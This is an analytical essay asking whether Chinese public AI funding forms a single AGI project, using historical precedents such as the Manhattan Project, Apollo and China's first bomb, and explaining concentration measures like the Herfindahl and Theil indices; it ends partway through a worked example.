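# Concentrated and dispersed funding as evidence of a single national AI project

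## The claim that China runs one AI project, and how its public money is organised

Public bodies at every level of the Chinese state pay for artificial intelligence. Ministries fund research, provinces and cities run investment funds and hand out subsidies, state banks lend, and state-owned telecom companies build data centres. Some foreign analysts describe this spending as one national effort, directed from Beijing, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Others see many funders with different aims, and companies that would pursue AGI anyway.

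The disagreement matters for policy outside China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the equipment they need to have a "DX rating", which in American defence procurement gives an order priority over a supplier's other orders. The recommendation gives a fair sketch of a single national project, with earmarked money under one authority and the legal power to put its orders ahead of other customers', but it describes no Chinese counterpart. Whether Beijing has such a project depends partly on how its public money is organised, and little of the argument on either side has examined the accounts.

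### The case for a directed effort

Matthew Johnson argues in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that China has fused frontier research and everyday deployment into a "single, state-directed project". His evidence is a series of plans and speeches. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed models and theory for "general" AI among its research goals. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore uncharted parts of the field. The city of Beijing backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020, and in 2023 it issued measures to pool computing power and fund research on large models. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions with "general AI" in their names, and Shanghai announced a programme of its own. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson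 treats all of this as part of the "new national system", the Party's phrase for mobilising state institutions, elite laboratories and firms to work together.

The argument includes almost no evidence about funding. The closest it comes to a figure is Anhui's offer of subsidies worth millions of dollars to some competition winners if they set up in the province. Provinces would also offer such subsidies if nobody in Beijing were coordinating them.

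The Chinese term that Johnson translates as AGI, 通用人工智能, can equally mean "general-purpose AI". Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability or exceed it. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, used the term in spring 2023, and a later article in the *People's Daily* defined it as AI that can do several kinds of task and called it a technology in its early stages. Even readers who agree on the term's meaning disagree about the AI+ plan, so the plan's text does not settle whether AGI is a national goal. Johnson takes the plan as proof that it is. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in the journal *American Affairs* (summer 2026), treats the same document as a plan for spreading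 AI through the economy, with a target of 70 per cent integration in six areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offer stronger evidence, because they look at organisations. The 2022 study described the work of some 30 Chinese institutions, chosen for their standing, publications and declared aims, as a starting point for a "watchboard" that would warn of Chinese advances. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) examined one city. In 2021 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the equipment maker Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform". The next year a group led by Peking University opened an institute in the same zone to build a "social simulator", a model of the city's population in which AI agents interact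 and learn. The CSET analysts regard this as a test bed for a national rollout, and they write that China's government and its companies share the goal of building AGI.

An institute needs premises and salaries, so its existence is better evidence of commitment than a speech. But the Wuhan study gives no budgets, and some of its findings suggest that China does not have a single project. It counts two large state-funded research blocs with different theories of how to reach AGI, and it stresses that China supports "multiple paths", including brain science. The computing centres it lists include one belonging to China Telecom and another belonging to China Mobile. These findings are compatible with a state that wants AGI and has chosen not to rely on a single team.

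Beijing's more recent statements about AI in general have been blunter. In February 2026 Xi told entrepreneurs and researchers at a technology park that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. The *New York Times* reported the visit, and Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* (2026), a Greek summary of that report, adds that the leadership prioritises practical uses over AGI. In September a senior official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed among its findings that China distributes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy backed by state capital. The committee is also claiming central direction, but the goal it names is foreign dependence on Chinese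 products, which a government could pursue without an AGI project.

### The case against

Sceptics have drawn more on funding as evidence, though still only to a limited extent. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic cites a much-publicised national "AI megaproject" that came to about $300 million and ended up as dozens of small research grants. He also cites a funding round in which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) grouped AGI with the metaverse and humanoid robots, and in which the planned data centres had just 1,024 graphics chips each. The Believer points to the state-owned Bank of China, which in January 2025 announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, with the main economic ministries and the leading technology firms present. The Skeptic replies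 that this is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, the American data-centre venture, and that the bank's money is also meant for robotics, low-altitude aviation, biomanufacturing and new materials. He also says that China, by one estimate, added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused.

*ChinaTalk* sided with the Skeptic in the debate, finding no moonshot and no centralised push. The Skeptic's comparison with Stargate tells us little about whether a single project exists, because it is about size and a country can run one on a small budget. The scattering of grants and chips is much more relevant. *ChinaTalk* said that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone, would alter its view. Since then, Beijing has adopted the AI+ plan and a Five-Year Plan that mentions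 AI more than fifty times. Even so, the *American Affairs* essay concluded in mid-2026 that the central government had not settled on any one approach, though it allowed that officials may now take superintelligence more seriously.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, on adoption of their free models and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. They talk about AGI as a turning point less often than American developers do, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions. Brookings infers this from products and industrial policy and does not examine Chinese budgets. It also notes that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect domestic chip makers. Beijing thus put chip makers ahead of laboratories short of computing power, which counts against the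 idea of a national AI project with first claim on chips. A government planning for AGI in the long term might accept the resulting shortage, but this would be an odd choice for one trying to build AGI as soon as possible.

In *China's Approach to AI*, Haiqing Yu (2026) takes a position between the camps. She summarises the approach with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans energy, data-centre locations, chips and training for talent, then lets firms compete using what it has built. She calls the result "managed pluralism". Provinces and cities compete as well. Her evidence is organisational: procurement mandates, tax breaks, and informal guidance that steers state-linked data centres towards several domestic chip makers at once, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. This evidence shows that the central state does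 a good deal of managing and also keeps rivals in business.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argued in late 2026 that observers of China mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the whole landscape. She was writing about whether the United States can risk slowing its own AI development, but her criticism also applies here. Her clearest example is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips the country lacks. Her evidence comes from model evaluations, staffing and supply constraints, and little of it concerns public finance. The same mistake is easy to make with money. A trillion yuan pledged to "AI" is a resource in her sense, but the pledge doesn't show how much of the money reaches a laboratory training a frontier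 model.

### Four hypotheses

"One project or not" is too coarse a question for this evidence. At least four arrangements are possible.

In a *single project*, one authority directs money, chips and staff to one AI goal and can override other claims on them. In a *managed portfolio*, the central government deliberately backs several competing laboratories and chip makers. Under *diffuse subsidy*, many public bodies fund AI for their own reasons, with no shared plan for allocating resources. In a *commercial race*, companies lead, using their own and investors' money, and the state follows or assists. Johnson's language fits the single project, and Yu's account is close to a managed portfolio. The scattered grants in the *ChinaTalk* debate look like diffuse subsidy, while Brookings describes something closer to a commercial race in which the state pushes adoption. A mixture is likely, and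 the arrangement may differ between chips, data centres and models.

Suppose two laboratories want the same ten thousand chips. Under a single project, somebody in Beijing decides which laboratory advances the goal and can take chips from the other. A central government with a managed portfolio would try to keep both running, perhaps by giving each a share. If the subsidy is diffuse, each laboratory turns to its own city or province, and the chips go wherever the local offer is best. In a commercial race, the chips go to whichever company pays more.

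The managed portfolio is the arrangement that observers most easily mistake for a single project, because both have a national plan, speeches by the leader, a central fund and a list of favoured firms. The Bank of China event, for example, brought the planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the body that supervises state companies together with Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu. That guest list could be read as a chain of command or as a set of competitors who all want financing. The two arrangements differ in who can withdraw resources from whom, which is decided at lower levels, in allocation decisions that governments seldom publish. Counting teams does not distinguish them, since a single project may deliberately run several in parallel, but its managers can shut one down and give its chips and engineers to another.

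### How public money reaches AI

Provinces, cities and counties carry out well over four fifths of government spending in China, and transfers from the central government fund a good part of this spending. Money that a city spends on computing may therefore have come from the central government, and the city's accounts alone will not always show this.

The central budget is the most visible channel. The Ministry of Finance drafts it, the National People's Congress approves it each March, and ministries and agencies distribute their shares, which for AI often means research grants. The National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main research funder according to the CSET analysts, issued a guide for AGI research in January 2025, with topics that matched the Wuhan simulator. Since 2024 the central government has also sold very long-dated special treasury bonds to fund projects that it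 classes as national strategy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, strongly influences which projects qualify. Provinces issue their own bonds within quotas that Beijing sets, mostly for construction that is expected to earn revenue, which can include computing centres.

In a government guidance fund, a state body puts in the first money and seeks outside capital, and managers buy stakes in favoured industries. Economists estimate that such funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Enikos, citing the *New York Times*. That total combines the decisions of many separate funds over more than two decades, so it is weaker evidence of a single plan than its size suggests. The finance ministry and MIIT now oversee a national AI Industry Investment Fund with an initial 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion).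 The *American Affairs* essay reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get access to national capital. Both levels of government then fund the investment and have a say in it.

State banks and state telecom operators are less directly tied to the government budget. The Bank of China's trillion yuan consists of equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, so the bank expects much of it back. China Telecom and China Mobile build data centres out of their own revenue and borrowing. Both are commercial companies, but the central state controls them and the Party picks their top managers. When Premier Li Qiang visited the big mobile operators, he urged them to make better use of their computing resources. That carried more weight than an ordinary politician's suggestion, but it was not an order to serve one laboratory.

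Computing vouchers are the most local of these channels. A city pays part of the bill when an AI company rents time on a data centre's machines. The NDRC encouraged the idea nationally in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu and other cities have adopted it. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reports that the usual subsidy is 30 to 60 per cent of the cost and the usual voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, although Hangzhou's have reached $1.1 million. The terms vary by city. Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese-made hardware and 30 per cent on foreign hardware, while Shanghai covers 80 per cent of some training fees. Hangzhou also pays a company 1 million yuan for releasing a model openly and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing.

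The Politburo and the State Council set the direction. The NDRC plans the national computing hubs, and MIIT and the finance ministry supervise the national fund. Below that, provinces and cities choose firms, set subsidy rates and pick sites, while the managers of banks, funds and telecom companies make their own investment choices under political supervision. The body that funds an institution does not always set its purpose. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, for example, holds a national designation from the science ministry but receives money from the province and the city. The *American Affairs* essay gives two accounts of how the western provinces came to host data centres. One passage says central planning forces them to specialise, while another says they found the role themselves because they had cheap power and land, without instruction from Beijing.

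### Payer, recipient, site and user

Because of these layers, we can ask four questions about any sum of public money: who provides it (the *payer*), who receives it (the *recipient*), where it is spent (the *site*), and who runs work on what it buys (the *user*). The same money can look concentrated by one of these measures and dispersed by another, and much of the public disagreement comes from people classifying it differently.

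In the ChinaTalk debate, the Believer and the Skeptic disagreed about whether the Bank of China's funding was concentrated because they looked at different aspects of it. The Believer looked first at who was paying, which was one state bank with the ministries in attendance, and later at location, since the bank's chairman had named the eight national computing hubs as a priority. The money looks concentrated by both measures. The Skeptic looked at the recipients, who range from chip firms to biomanufacturers, and by that measure it is dispersed. Neither had the figures wrong, but nobody in the debate could say who would end up using the machines.

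| Public money | Payer | Recipient | Site | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National "AI megaproject", about $300 million | Central government | Dozens of small research projects | Wherever the teams work | The research teams |
| Bank of China pledge, 1 trillion yuan | One state bank | Firms in many industries | National hubs a priority for computing | Open |
| Hangzhou computing voucher | The city | An AI company, which passes the money to a data centre | The data centre where it rents | The AI company |
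| China Mobile centre in Wuhan | A state telecom operator | Builders and equipment suppliers | Wuhan | Whoever rents the machines |

The megaproject has one payer and many recipients, so anyone who studied only the central budget would call it concentrated. Funding can just as easily look dispersed when a single organisation has the use of everything it buys. If five provinces each paid a different builder for a data centre on their own territory, then rented all the machines to one laboratory, the payers, recipients and sites would each be split evenly among five. Only a list of users would show that one laboratory had all the capacity. That list is the hardest of the four to get, because operators rarely publish who is running what on their chips, whereas payers appear in budgets, recipients often appear in company filings, and data centres are large enough to photograph.

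## What past single projects looked like in the accounts

We know who used the resources in a few past projects. The United States has published what the atomic bomb and the Moon landings cost, and historians have reconstructed a good deal about China's first nuclear weapon. In each case, one authority directed money, materials and staff to one goal. These cases therefore show what a single project can look like in the accounts, and how much of it an outsider could have seen at the time.

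### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942. By the end of 1945 it had cost $1.89 billion. The costs by site in the table come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The split between building and running costs comes from Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), which took it from an earlier history.

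| Site or purpose | Cost to end of 1945 | Share of total | Part of it spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
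| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% | 59% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's physicists designed the weapons, accounted for 4 per cent. Wellerstein argues that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of research, and nearly three quarters of the spending went on plant. Less than a tenth went on research, so a foreign analyst searching American research budgets for signs of a bomb would have missed most of the spending.

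Groves also paid for rival methods at the same time. Oak Ridge had one plant that enriched uranium by pushing gas through filters ($512 million), another that separated it with magnets ($478 million) and a much smaller one that used heat. Hanford made plutonium, a different bomb fuel, and the heavy water plants were a backup in case Hanford's graphite reactors performed poorly. These methods belonged to one project because Groves and his superiors could expand or drop any of them. So China's support for "multiple paths" to AGI, which the CSET analysts stress, does not prove that it lacks a single project.

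A map in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, which Wellerstein compiled from contract listings and wartime files, marks several hundred places, including universities, factories and government offices. That count makes the project look dispersed, but two places accounted for most of its cost. Only a few contractors ran the biggest plants: DuPont at Hanford, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge.

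The Manhattan Project, though large, was a small part of the federal budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the total to 1946 at $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate. In its peak year the project accounted for 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of national output. The 1 per cent is approximate because the Congressional Research Service gives the peak year as 1946, while Brookings gives it as 1944, when the government was spending far more.

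Some of what the project used never appeared in its costs. Copper was scarce in wartime, so the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge. Groves could also give an order the top procurement rating, AAA, when a shortage threatened to delay the work, and the supplier then had to fill that order before anyone else's. The power to borrow Treasury silver and to go ahead of other buyers comes closer to the definition of a single project than any item in the budget.

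### How Congress paid for a bomb it didn't know about

At first, officials took money that Congress had voted for other Army purposes, but by early 1944 this was no longer enough. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who reconstructed the episode, describes how Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and senior colleagues asked the leaders of the House and Senate for $800 million. Stimson also asked them to hide the money and discourage questions about it. Only seven or eight legislators knew. Edmondson read the floor debates on that year's military spending bill and found that nobody had questioned the item.

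Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, reminded him in a secret memo, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), that the money came partly from the appropriation for the Corps of Engineers and partly from one called "Expediting Production". The second suited the purpose well because the U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the Military Establishment* (1944) let the War Department use it to buy equipment, put up buildings, acquire land and do anything else that the Secretary thought would speed up military production.

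The sum printed beside this heading in the 1944 act is $100.

The act did not need to show a large figure, because a clause some twenty pages later kept the previous year's appropriations available until June 1945 and merged them with the new ones under the same headings. Another clause let the department move limited sums between headings. The carried-over balance probably explains the gap between the $800 million in Edmondson's account and the $100 in the statute, but the act doesn't mention the bomb, so its text can't confirm this. Anyone who looks only at new appropriations in Chinese budgets could miss money in the same way.

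Even so, the project kept attracting attention, though rarely because of its budget. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the Senate set up a committee in March 1941 to investigate defence contracts, led by Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, and gave it $15,000 to start work. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was assembling the Hanford site. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Groves had Stimson ask the senator to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take responsibility for it. Truman learned what the project was only after he became President in April 1945.

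In the Nuclear Museum's version, Truman went to Stimson after noticing millions of dollars flowing into "Expediting Production" without explanation. The account involving land purchases is better supported. The Department of Energy gives a month and a place, and Patterson, writing less than two years later, recalled that the committee had decided to visit the installation at Pasco and that the War Department had refused.

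Patterson was more worried by then about Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan. Engel sat on the subcommittee that handled military spending and often toured Army sites to look for waste. The department had already talked him out of one visit. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Two friendlier colleagues suggested showing him a rough breakdown of the spending on land, housing, roads and industrial buildings, and Patterson recommended doing so, hoping it would satisfy Engel for a while. Such a breakdown could be accurate and still give no clue to the project's purpose. Engel eventually got permission to tour Oak Ridge.

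The project now employed about 120,000 people, and Patterson admitted that it had trouble finding enough workers. Members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents. Oak Ridge alone had grown to about 75,000 inhabitants, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, and Wellerstein cites records that put the project's electricity use at roughly 0.9 per cent of national generation. A vague budget heading could hide the project's purpose, but not its land, hiring and construction. These led Truman and Engel to ask about the project, even though nobody had questioned its appropriations in debate.

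### Apollo, a single project in plain sight

NASA had no reason to hide the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. It cost $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year, 1966, it took 2.2 per cent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service. The often-quoted figure of more than 4 per cent is for NASA as a whole.

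Hardware was Apollo's largest expense, as it had been in the Manhattan Project. The Saturn V rocket cost $6.4 billion, the command and service modules $3.7 billion and the lunar modules $2.2 billion. Flight operations cost $1.6 billion.

Apollo's money went all over the country. Boeing built the rocket's first stage in New Orleans. North American Aviation and Douglas built the second and third stages in California, where North American also made the command module. Grumman made the lunar module on Long Island, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance computer. NASA tested engines in Mississippi, launched from Florida and ran the missions from Houston. By its own count, more than 20,000 firms and universities took part. NASA spread the work partly because no one company could build everything, and doing so probably helped it in Congress.

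Apollo had one payer and one user, and its contractors were making parts that had to fit together, but from the list of recipients alone it would look a lot like a diffuse subsidy for aerospace firms. In April 1962 President Kennedy also gave the programme the DX rating, the same procurement priority that the U.S.-China commission now recommends for an American AGI project.

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with a third federal effort, the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. Over 35 years the government spent $118 billion on this research in 2008 dollars, more than it spent on Apollo. In the peak years, from 1975 to 1980, annual spending was about the same as Apollo's average. Funding also rose and then fell steeply, as it had for the other two. But the research pursued several kinds of energy at once, for reasons that sometimes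 conflicted, and it depended on private customers wanting the results, so it was not a single project. A large total or a sudden surge is therefore not enough to identify a single project, because a government with several aims can produce both.

### China's first bomb

The Chinese precedent matters more here, since it shows what Beijing has done when it gave one project priority over others. Mao Zedong authorised a bomb programme in January 1955, largely in response to American nuclear threats, according to the Nuclear Museum. The leadership's guidelines of July 1958 called for concentrating people, materials and money on it. Other projects for the country's reconstruction "will have to take second place", as translated in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* In late 1962, after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, the Party put a special commission under Premier Zhou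 Enlai in charge of the programme. Its fifteen members included seven vice-premiers, so ministries had nobody to appeal to if they didn't want to give up steel or engineers.

*China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the standard history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, estimates that China's bomb programme cost 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, or about $4.1 billion, up to 1964.

The main sites of China's bomb project were in the thinly populated west. A plant at Lanzhou, in Gansu province, enriched the uranium, and workers at Jiuquan, in the same province, made it into the bomb's core. The weapon's designers worked near Haiyan in Qinghai, and the test site was at Lop Nur in Xinjiang. Many more organisations contributed from elsewhere. According to Chinese official histories, 26 ministries and academies, 20 provinces and regions, and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities took part, so a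 list of participants would have looked as scattered as today's AI funding does.

Outsiders could hardly have worked any of this out from spending. Barnett (1966), in *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, put the cost at $2.5 billion. An Army engineer studying at the US Army War College, he listed the facilities that a bomb requires, priced each by its American equivalent and added running costs. He also collected other people's estimates. The most common was about $250 million. An analyst in Taiwan thought the cost was at least $1.5 billion. One American scholar had written that the programme cost about 2 per cent of China's national output, without making clear whether he meant one year's output or every year's. If he meant every year's, the total would be $6.8 billion. The highest of these figures is 27 times the lowest, and both were circulating after the test, when everybody knew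 that the project existed.

The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* explains a weakness in Barnett's method. What Americans would spend to reproduce a foreign plant may have little to do with what it cost the country that built it, because that country's industry and know-how are different. Barnett considered the official exchange rate useless for converting such costs, yet the dollar figure in Lewis and Xue implies a rate not far from it, so their yuan figure is safer to use. The same problem arises when anyone converts a Chinese AI budget into dollars to compare it with an American one.

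### The estimate of August 1964

US intelligence agencies were better at finding the sites than at interpreting them. On 26 August 1964 they completed a special estimate of how soon China might test a bomb. They had concluded from satellite photographs that the installation at Lop Nur was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. They had also found the plant at Lanzhou and what they took for a plutonium reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. But on balance they expected no test until after the end of the year.

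China exploded its first bomb on 16 October, seven weeks later.

The analysts identified the test site correctly but misjudged the bomb because they thought China lacked the material for it. They expected the first device to use plutonium, and the reactor at Baotou seemed to have started too recently to have made enough. They did not think Lanzhou was yet producing uranium pure enough for a weapon, but it was, and the bomb contained about 15 kilograms of it. The uranium came as a surprise when American laboratories examined the fallout.

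More than a year after the test, Barnett still doubted that the Lanzhou plant could have supplied the uranium for the bomb, partly because the Soviet Union had delayed the generators for a nearby dam, which probably left the plant short of power. He suggested that China had finished the enrichment with small machines scattered around universities and factories, which he found easier to believe than that the plant had worked better than expected. He conceded that nobody had reported a large facility of that kind.

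In hindsight, the agencies should have given more weight to the readiness of the test site, because a poor country is unlikely to finish an expensive site in the desert long before it has something to test there. They acknowledged that a test in 1964 was possible but misjudged the odds. Even so, the case is awkward for anyone who hopes to identify an AI project from photographs of data centres, because the analysts of 1964 knew that the project existed and where its most important buildings were, yet were wrong about what one of them was producing.

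### The secret chip machine

The December 2025 Reuters article *How China built its "Manhattan Project" to rival the West in AI chips* describes a more recent effort that comes closer to AI, a secret attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China.

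According to Reuters, a team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype chipmaking machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate extreme-ultraviolet light, but it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

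The chain of command that Reuters describes would fit a single project. The work belonged to a semiconductor strategy under Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier close to Xi Jinping who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinated a web of companies and state research institutes across the country, with thousands of engineers. Some recruits worked under false names. Around a hundred recent graduates worked on taking apart and copying components of existing lithography machines.

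Reuters reported much less about the money. Experts recruited from abroad received signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), along with help to buy a home. Reuters gave no overall budget and did not say how the central government, Shenzhen, Huawei and the institutes split the cost. We know more about who was giving the orders than about who was paying, whereas with Chinese AI we usually know more about who is paying.

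Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government confirmed its account. The machine's performance, the target dates and the extent of Huawei's authority over the other participants remain unconfirmed. If the report is right, Beijing is willing to run a tightly controlled project to remove a specific bottleneck. That makes a similar project for AGI only somewhat more plausible, because a lithography machine has a known design that somebody else has already built. A government could also concentrate on making one while leaving its AI laboratories to compete for the chips.

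### The zone in "AI 2027"

The most detailed picture of a single Chinese AGI project is fictional. It appears in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In the scenario, Xi Jinping commits China in mid-2026 to catching up with the United States, and the country's leading companies start pooling their research under an invented firm called DeepCent. The government sets up a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant on the east coast. The DeepCent-led group uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the zone. China as a whole has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

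The scenario is not evidence about China, and mid-2026 has now passed. It is useful because it attaches the right kind of numbers to the word "concentrated". The first is a share of use, and the second is a share of new equipment by location. A government that decided to centralise would inherit chips already in dozens of cities, and moving them would be slow and expensive, so its decision would show up first in where the new chips went. An analyst who looked only at the total stock might not notice the change for a year or more.

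### What the cases have in common

In the three historical cases, one body set the goal and could take what it needed from others. Most of the evidence for this is outside the budget, in priority ratings, borrowed silver and a commission that included seven vice-premiers. Where we have a breakdown of the spending, most of the money went to facilities and hardware, and relatively little paid for the scientists who later became famous. The work was spread across many contractors and institutions, so we should expect a large single project to have a long list of recipients. The two American projects took only 1 or 2 per cent of federal spending at their peak.

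The big specialised plant is the hardest of these features to apply to AI. In 1944 the US government was the only plausible customer for an enrichment plant on the scale of Oak Ridge's, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing. A data centre can train a frontier model one month and run an online shop's recommendations the next. Unless we also know who is using it, finding a very large data centre is therefore weaker evidence of a single project than finding the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was.

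Another limit, which no amount of archival work can remove, is that we can study only the projects that somebody later revealed. Those three all visibly succeeded. A project that failed quietly, or that is still secret, may have spread its money more carefully. Even the Manhattan Project's records have gaps. Brookings notes that the yearly cost of each facility is apparently unknown, and about a third of the official history that Groves commissioned remains classified, according to Statecraft. Historians pay even less attention to cases in which a country's spending looked like a secret project but wasn't one. Without more of those cases, we can recognise the pattern that a single project leaves but can't tell how often ordinary government spending leaves the same one.

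## How to measure whether money is concentrated

The shares in *AI 2027* are easy to read because one group and one zone dominate. Real accounts are rarely that lopsided, so we need measures that also work when no single share dominates. Economists have several, developed mostly to study monopoly and inequality. All of them start from the share of the total that each payer, recipient, site or user accounts for.

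### Four measures

The simplest measure is the largest share, meaning the fraction of all funding that goes to the largest recipient. If the leading laboratory receives 30 of every 100 yuan, the largest share is 0.3. An analyst looking for a favoured laboratory will want this number first, and needs only the leader's funding and the total to calculate it. But the result is 0.3 whether the leader has three rivals with almost as much funding or seventy with very little.

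The Herfindahl index (HHI) takes in everybody. The analyst squares each share and adds up the results:

HHI = Σ s²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI) gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which scores 2,600 on a scale that runs to 10,000. If the shares are written as fractions, the scale runs from 0 to 1 (ProMarket, 2024), and the same market scores 0.26. For funding, the HHI on this second scale is the chance that two yuan picked at random from the total went to the same recipient.

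Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A recipient with 30 per cent of the funding adds 0.09 to the index, while one with 3 per cent adds 0.0009. This helps when records are poor, because an analyst who knows the total and the big recipients can miss dozens of small ones without much error. For the same reason, the index would hardly change if many new small laboratories appeared.

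An HHI of 0.26 is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it to the effective number, 1/HHI, which is the number of equal holders that would give the same concentration. For the four firms it is about 3.8. In *The Anatomy of Concentration*, Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024) give the example of six firms, the largest with 49 per cent and the smallest with 1.6 per cent, that have an effective number of three.

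The Theil index comes from the study of inequality. For N places with shares s, and with ln as the natural logarithm, it is

T = Σ s·ln(sN)

*The Young Person's Guide to the Theil Index* (Conceição and Ferreira, 2000) explains the index as a comparison between what each group has and its "fair share". If there are ten provinces, a fair share is a tenth, and sN is the ratio of a province's actual share to that tenth. The index is zero when all the provinces get the same amount and ln N when one gets everything. The benchmark can also be something other than an equal split. The guide compares income with population, and in 1970 the richer half of the world's countries had 36 per cent of the people and 82 per cent of the income. Chinese provinces differ enormously in size, so each one's share of AI money could be compared with its share of the economy.

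Rosenbluth (1955), in *Measures of Concentration*, pointed out that inequality and concentration are different things. A monopoly is as concentrated as a market can be, but it has no inequality because it has only one firm. Similarly, the Theil index is zero whether two provinces or 31 split the money evenly, although the effective numbers are 2 and 31. The Theil index therefore depends on whether the analyst's list includes the provinces that got nothing. If ten of China's 31 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities share the money equally, the Theil index is zero on a list of the ten and 1.13 on a list of all 31, while the effective number is 10 on both lists.

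These measures can also rank the same cases differently. In American data for 1947, Rosenbluth found that the top three firms held a larger share of assets in cigarettes than in motor vehicles, while the top firm alone held a larger share in motor vehicles. The measures can also show opposite trends. Ahern and colleagues found that the effective number of employers in the average American industry fell by 40 per cent between 1990 and 2013. When they used a related measure that gives more weight to the number of firms, the effective number rose by about 7 per cent between 1990 and 2020. Their paper had not been peer reviewed, but the arithmetic behind the contrast is sound. Anyone who claims that China's AI funding is becoming more concentrated should name the index and, if possible, try a second one.

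### A hundred billion yuan spent in three ways

Suppose that China spends 100 billion yuan on AI computing. All the sums in this example are invented.

In case A, each of ten provinces puts 10 billion into its own computing park, which local companies use. Every share is 0.1, so the HHI is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the effective number is 10, whether we count payers or recipients.

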